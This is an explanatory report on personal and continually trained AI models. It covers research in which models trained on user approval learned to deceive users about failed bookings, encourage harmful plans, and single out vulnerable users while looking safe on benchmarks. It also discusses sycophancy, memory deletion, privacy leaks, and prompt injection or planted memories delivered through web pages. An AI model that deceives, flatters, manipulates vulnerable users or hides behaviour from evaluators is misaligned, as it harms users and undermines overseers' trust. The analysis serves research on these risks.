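*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) had already tested a more extreme version of this training. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model whose safety training made it behave well in nearly all of their test situations. In each round, the model talked to simulated users, another language model rated its replies as those users would, and the researchers trained the model on the highest-rated and lowest-rated replies. They repeated this until approval stopped rising.

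They used about 128,000 opening situations of four kinds:

- In therapy-like conversations, the user wants to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, and approves of encouragement.
- In booking conversations, the booking tool fails. The user can't see this and dislikes hearing about errors.
- In advice conversations, the user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and gives better ratings later after trying it.
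- In political conversations, the user approves of agreement.

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds in all four. The chatbot told users that failed bookings had succeeded, or tried to talk them out of the trip by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in that weather. Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion weights learned similar behaviour.

At first, every simulated user rewarded harmful answers, which is unrealistic for therapy, so the researchers made only some of the therapy users vulnerable. A short background in the context suggested that these users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, while the others were independent and gave sensible ratings. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to encourage their harmful plans and behaved properly with everyone else.

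Such a small share can be enough because the model reads the user's background before it answers. These invented approval scores show which behaviour earns the most:

| Behaviour | Ordinary users (98%) | Vulnerable users (2%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest with everyone | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.790 |
| Encouraging with everyone | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.116 |
| Encouraging only with vulnerable users | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.802 |

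Targeting vulnerable users gives the highest average, but it is only 0.012 above the average for honesty, so a developer who watches the average would hardly notice the difference. Training puts the behaviour into the weights, but a description of the user in the context is also needed to trigger it. Williams and colleagues point out that an assistant's memory of a user could provide such a description.

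They tried two main remedies. The first, mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data, did little to reduce harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, even when those examples made up 75% of the data. It did improve the model's scores on public tests of sycophancy and toxicity, so the model looked safer than it was.

The second remedy was to have GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before each round of training. This often helped, but no version tested worked best in every setting. In the booking setting, the chatbot stopped lying about failed bookings and instead learned to steer users away from booking, which is harder to detect. In the therapy and political settings, the model could still learn clearly harmful behaviour from the borderline conversations that the filter let through.

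The public tests often showed no change after training, even when every user had rewarded harmful answers. When only 2% of therapy users were vulnerable, the trained model scored no differently from the original. OpenAI's tests also failed to detect GPT-4o's flattery, but it was widespread enough to show up within two days. Behaviour aimed at only 2% of users might go unnoticed for much longer.

The experiment had no real users, and the researchers designed the ratings to reward harm. It therefore shows what a model can learn if some users reward harm, but not how common such users are.

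### How strongly people prefer agreement

Later evidence suggests that most people reward agreement only weakly. Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined three collections of human choices between answers. In HH-RLHF, paid workers chose as if they had written the requests themselves. The votes in Chatbot Arena came from visitors to an open website, and those in Community Alignment from people in five countries. The researchers compared how agreeable the preferred answer was with how agreeable the alternative was:

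| Collection | Preferred answer more agreeable (%) | Equally agreeable (%) | Less agreeable (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5 | 39.6 | 24.9 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4 | 51.8 | 19.8 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8 | 69.8 | 14.3 |

The preference for agreement was often strongest where agreement was appropriate, such as when the user's factual claim was correct. But Chatbot Arena voters also favoured agreement with moral claims that the researchers had classed as invalid, with the more agreeable answer winning 23.4 percentage points more often than it lost. In Community Alignment, it lost slightly more often than it won. The result therefore depends on who is choosing and what the researchers ask them to judge.

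The targeting that Williams and colleagues found could occur even when the average preference is weak, because it required only a small group with a strong preference and some way to recognise that group. In the human data, the preference for agreeable answers was stronger when users seemed unwilling to hear disagreement. A model could learn to recognise such users from their messages, although this analysis didn't test whether one would.

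Replacing human ratings with an automated judge doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small Llama model with judges that either emphasised or played down values such as empathy and supportiveness. After 1,000 steps, inappropriate agreement was 2.95 points higher with the judges that emphasised them. They had picked 20 values likely to have this effect, and values chosen at random sometimes raised the rate and sometimes lowered it.

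### From shared models to personal ones

Williams and colleagues expect that the effects they found would be worse if each user had a separate adapter, but they didn't test this. One reason to agree is that a personal model gets all its feedback from one person, so if that person rewards harmful encouragement, the model wouldn't have to learn which users are vulnerable. But one person provides far fewer ratings than millions do, so the training might be too weak or noisy to produce a consistent strategy.

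Engram, a company that launched in June 2026 with $98 million in funding, is working towards personal models. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *Memory and Continual Learning*, co-founder Jessy Lin describes a future in which "everybody has their own model". For now, Engram trains models for teams, mostly by adding adapters to existing models. Its chief executive, Dan Biderman, says teams are easier to start with because they have collected documents for years. Engram says on the jobs site of General Catalyst, one of its investors, that it takes strong pre-trained models and uses its computing power to train them on the customer's material.

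One of Engram's arguments is efficiency. In the launch announcement, Venture Capital Access Online's *Engram Launches with $98M to Build AI That Actually Knows Your Organization* (2026), co-founder Sabri Eyuboglu gives the example of a 70,000-word contract. The text takes up about 400 kilobytes, but a model's internal states for it can exceed 100 gigabytes. Engram wants to process such text once, in advance, and reports matching leading models with as little as a hundredth of the tokens.

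Lin also argues that a trained model can make connections nobody asked for, such as noticing that a colleague's project is relevant to yours. A search tool returns only what someone searches for. Lin's argument fits the earlier evidence that training works well for information scattered over many examples, but those experiments used direct questions and didn't test unprompted suggestions.

Biderman acknowledges that it is challenging to put constantly changing facts into a model's weights and "pretty hard" to keep training the model without destroying it.

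Engram's more recent *Learning in a world of notes* (2026) avoids part of this problem by keeping the facts in notes. One agent writes notes about a workspace, and Engram uses reinforcement learning and a LoRA adapter to train another agent to use them. The notes stay the same during training, while the second agent learns which ones to read and when to check the original documents. On three workspaces, including a synthetic law firm with about 100 million tokens of files, training raised accuracy by 7 to 20 percentage points. The trained model still beat the untrained one after 23 million tokens of edits to the text, so it had apparently learned general ways of using notes in addition to any particular facts.

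The reward in these experiments was accuracy minus a penalty for cost, so the agent had no direct incentive to please anyone. In the podcast, however, Lin describes products that train partly on users' conversations and feedback. If users' approval becomes the reward, the model has an incentive to flatter them.

### Inspecting and deleting a user's history

Loomba and Leong note that applications usually keep what they save about a user in searchable storage. Legally, this storage may resemble an ordinary database of personal information, with rights of access, correction and deletion. It is much harder to see what a model has learned in training.

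A profile can be easier to inspect than a transcript because it records what the system has inferred about the user. California's privacy law treats such inferences as personal information when a company uses them to profile a consumer. A model that rereads a transcript may make the same inferences without recording them.

If a user asked a personal model what it knows, the answer would be poor evidence. Fang and colleagues found that their adapters often invented answers about things they could no longer recall. When Williams and colleagues let a trained model reason before it answered, it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user. Specialists can do better. A check developed by Amjith and colleagues found most of the hidden preferences they looked for, but it ranked 30 known candidates, and a person's medical history can't be reduced to such a list.

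How easily a developer can delete information depends on where it is stored. The following requirements come from how each method works, not from a test of deletion:

| Storage | To delete everything about a user | To delete one fact |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript | Delete the conversations | Delete every message that reveals it |
| Profile or notes | Delete the notes and the conversations behind them | Delete the entry and its source, or the next summary may restore it |
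| Separate adapter | Delete the adapter and its training data | Train a new adapter without the fact |
| Shared weights | Retrain from a version that never had the user's data | Retrain from a version that never had the fact |

An adapter that the developer keeps separate is no harder to delete than a file of notes. Removing what a model learned from one person is much harder when the weights are shared, because returning to an older version would undo the update for everyone.

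Cartridges, an earlier method by some of Engram's founders, falls between text and weights. AI Engineer's *Enterprise AI memory and agent infrastructure* describes it as training a compact cache for a collection of documents, and the model can reuse that cache for later questions. A developer could delete such a cache as easily as an adapter, but a user couldn't read either one.

Removing a single fact is easier if the developer trains a new adapter from scratch for each update, as Dennis and colleagues do, than if each update builds on the last. Once the developer deletes the fact and the exchanges made from it from the training data, the next adapter won't contain it.

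A developer might instead train the model to stop giving the answer, which is called unlearning. The model may still retain some of what it learned. When models could no longer use invented facts they had learned, they still kept most of the gain in the likelihood they assigned to those facts. That forgetting was accidental, so applying the result to deliberate unlearning is an inference. Instructions in the context are no substitute either, since counter-evidence did little to change a persona after long training.

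Deleting an adapter also has no effect on other models that have already trained on its answers. In the experiments on subliminal learning, student models acquired a teacher model's preference for owls by training only on lists of numbers the teacher had generated. We can infer little from this about whether private facts can spread in the same way.

### Leaks to other people

While a model's weights stay fixed, one person's transcript or profile can't affect another person's answers unless an application puts it in that other person's context. But an assistant can still use information from one part of a person's life in another part where it doesn't belong. Lin imagines an assistant recommending sheets because the user trained a model on a GPU the week before. She wants to keep memories of work and home separate.

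When users share a model's weights, they all use whatever it has learned. The models trained on invented facts could repeat those facts to anyone, but they had seen each one many times, often in many different wordings. It doesn't follow that a model would remember an address that one person mentioned once among millions of conversations.

Fine-tuning on complete conversations can teach a model the user's own words, while training on thumbs-up ratings reinforces the model's replies, which contain less of what the user wrote. However, a reply can repeat a private detail, and a thumbs-up on that reply then helps train the model to produce it again. This risk follows from the training method, but none of the feedback experiments described here measured it.

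Training one model for a whole team is also difficult because its members may not all be allowed to see the same information. A law firm, for example, may have to keep one client's files from lawyers who work for another client. A search tool can check each lawyer's permissions before it opens a document, but an adapter trained on all the files gives every lawyer the same weights. This is a practical issue because, according to AI Engineer, Engram and the legal software company Harvey are developing models that find precedents across a firm's client matters. The firm could have a separate adapter for each set of permissions, or it could keep confidential facts in notes and train the model only to use the notes.

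Even the second option may let some facts into the weights, because the training tasks come from the same workspace. To check, researchers could remove a fact from the notes and the original files, then ask the trained model about it.

Storing a user's private details in weights may be safer in one respect than storing them as text. When an application fetches a text profile, the details sit in the context next to other text the model is reading, including web pages from strangers. A malicious page could contain instructions to reveal them. An adapter doesn't put the details in the context as readable text, but the model might still recall them, so a direct comparison would be needed to establish whether adapters are safer.

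### False and planted information

If a memory system wrongly concludes that a user no longer has a gluten allergy, the mistake can affect every later recommendation. Loomba and Leong treat this as a legal problem as well as a technical one, because European law requires personal data to be accurate and gives people a right to correct it. They also warn that attackers have a reason to manipulate any memory that affects later behaviour, for example through a document or web page that the assistant reads.

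A transcript keeps a false claim about a user beside its source, so a reader can see, for example, that a supposed allergy came from a conversation about a friend's cake. A profile may keep only the claim, but the user can find that line and correct it. If the model is trained on the claim, the user has no line to correct, and the claim may affect answers in ways the user doesn't connect with it.

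Forgetting could help the user if the model has learned a false fact. The models that learned twenty facts one after another lost more than half of the answers, so the false fact might fade too, whereas a note stays until someone changes it. But a developer who retrains the model on the same stored facts every night would keep teaching it the mistake. Without the list of facts, the user would find it hard to tell whether the model had forgotten the mistake.

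Williams and colleagues think users' ratings could also train a model, deliberately or by accident, to behave harmfully only with people who have a particular profile. In a shared model, this behaviour might affect anyone with a similar profile. A separate adapter should limit it to the person who gave the ratings. That is an advantage over shared training, but not over text.

### Keeping a model's safety training

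A transcript or profile can work against a model's safety training, as the experiments with flattering answers and harmful examples showed. That effect ends when the text leaves the context, whereas the effect of fine-tuning can continue in every later conversation.

Training on simulated ratings overcame Llama's safety training within a few rounds, but those ratings directly rewarded harmful behaviour. Most people would train a personal model on harmless material, such as plans, emails and questions about work. Williams and colleagues mention research from 2023 in which further training weakened a model's safety behaviour, and they expect developers to keep adding safety examples for that reason.

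Some earlier experiments also suggest that ordinary personal training could weaken a model's refusals. Learning twenty harmless facts made one model worse at unrelated problems, and a personal adapter made another worse at general exam questions. But those tests measured knowledge and reasoning, and a model could do worse on them and still refuse dangerous requests, so the effect on refusals is only an inference. A direct test would measure how often the model refuses such requests before and after the training.

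Providers would also find personal models harder to check. OpenAI had one new version of GPT-4o to examine before launch and still missed the problem, despite using expert testers and a trial group of users. A service that updated each user's model nightly would produce a new model for every user each day, with no trial group to test any of them.

Automated judges could do some of this work. Williams and colleagues found that such judges detected the more obvious harmful behaviour. However, only the developer could run this check, because it needs conversations like those used in training. For a personal model, those are the user's private conversations, so the provider would have to let a person or another model read them.
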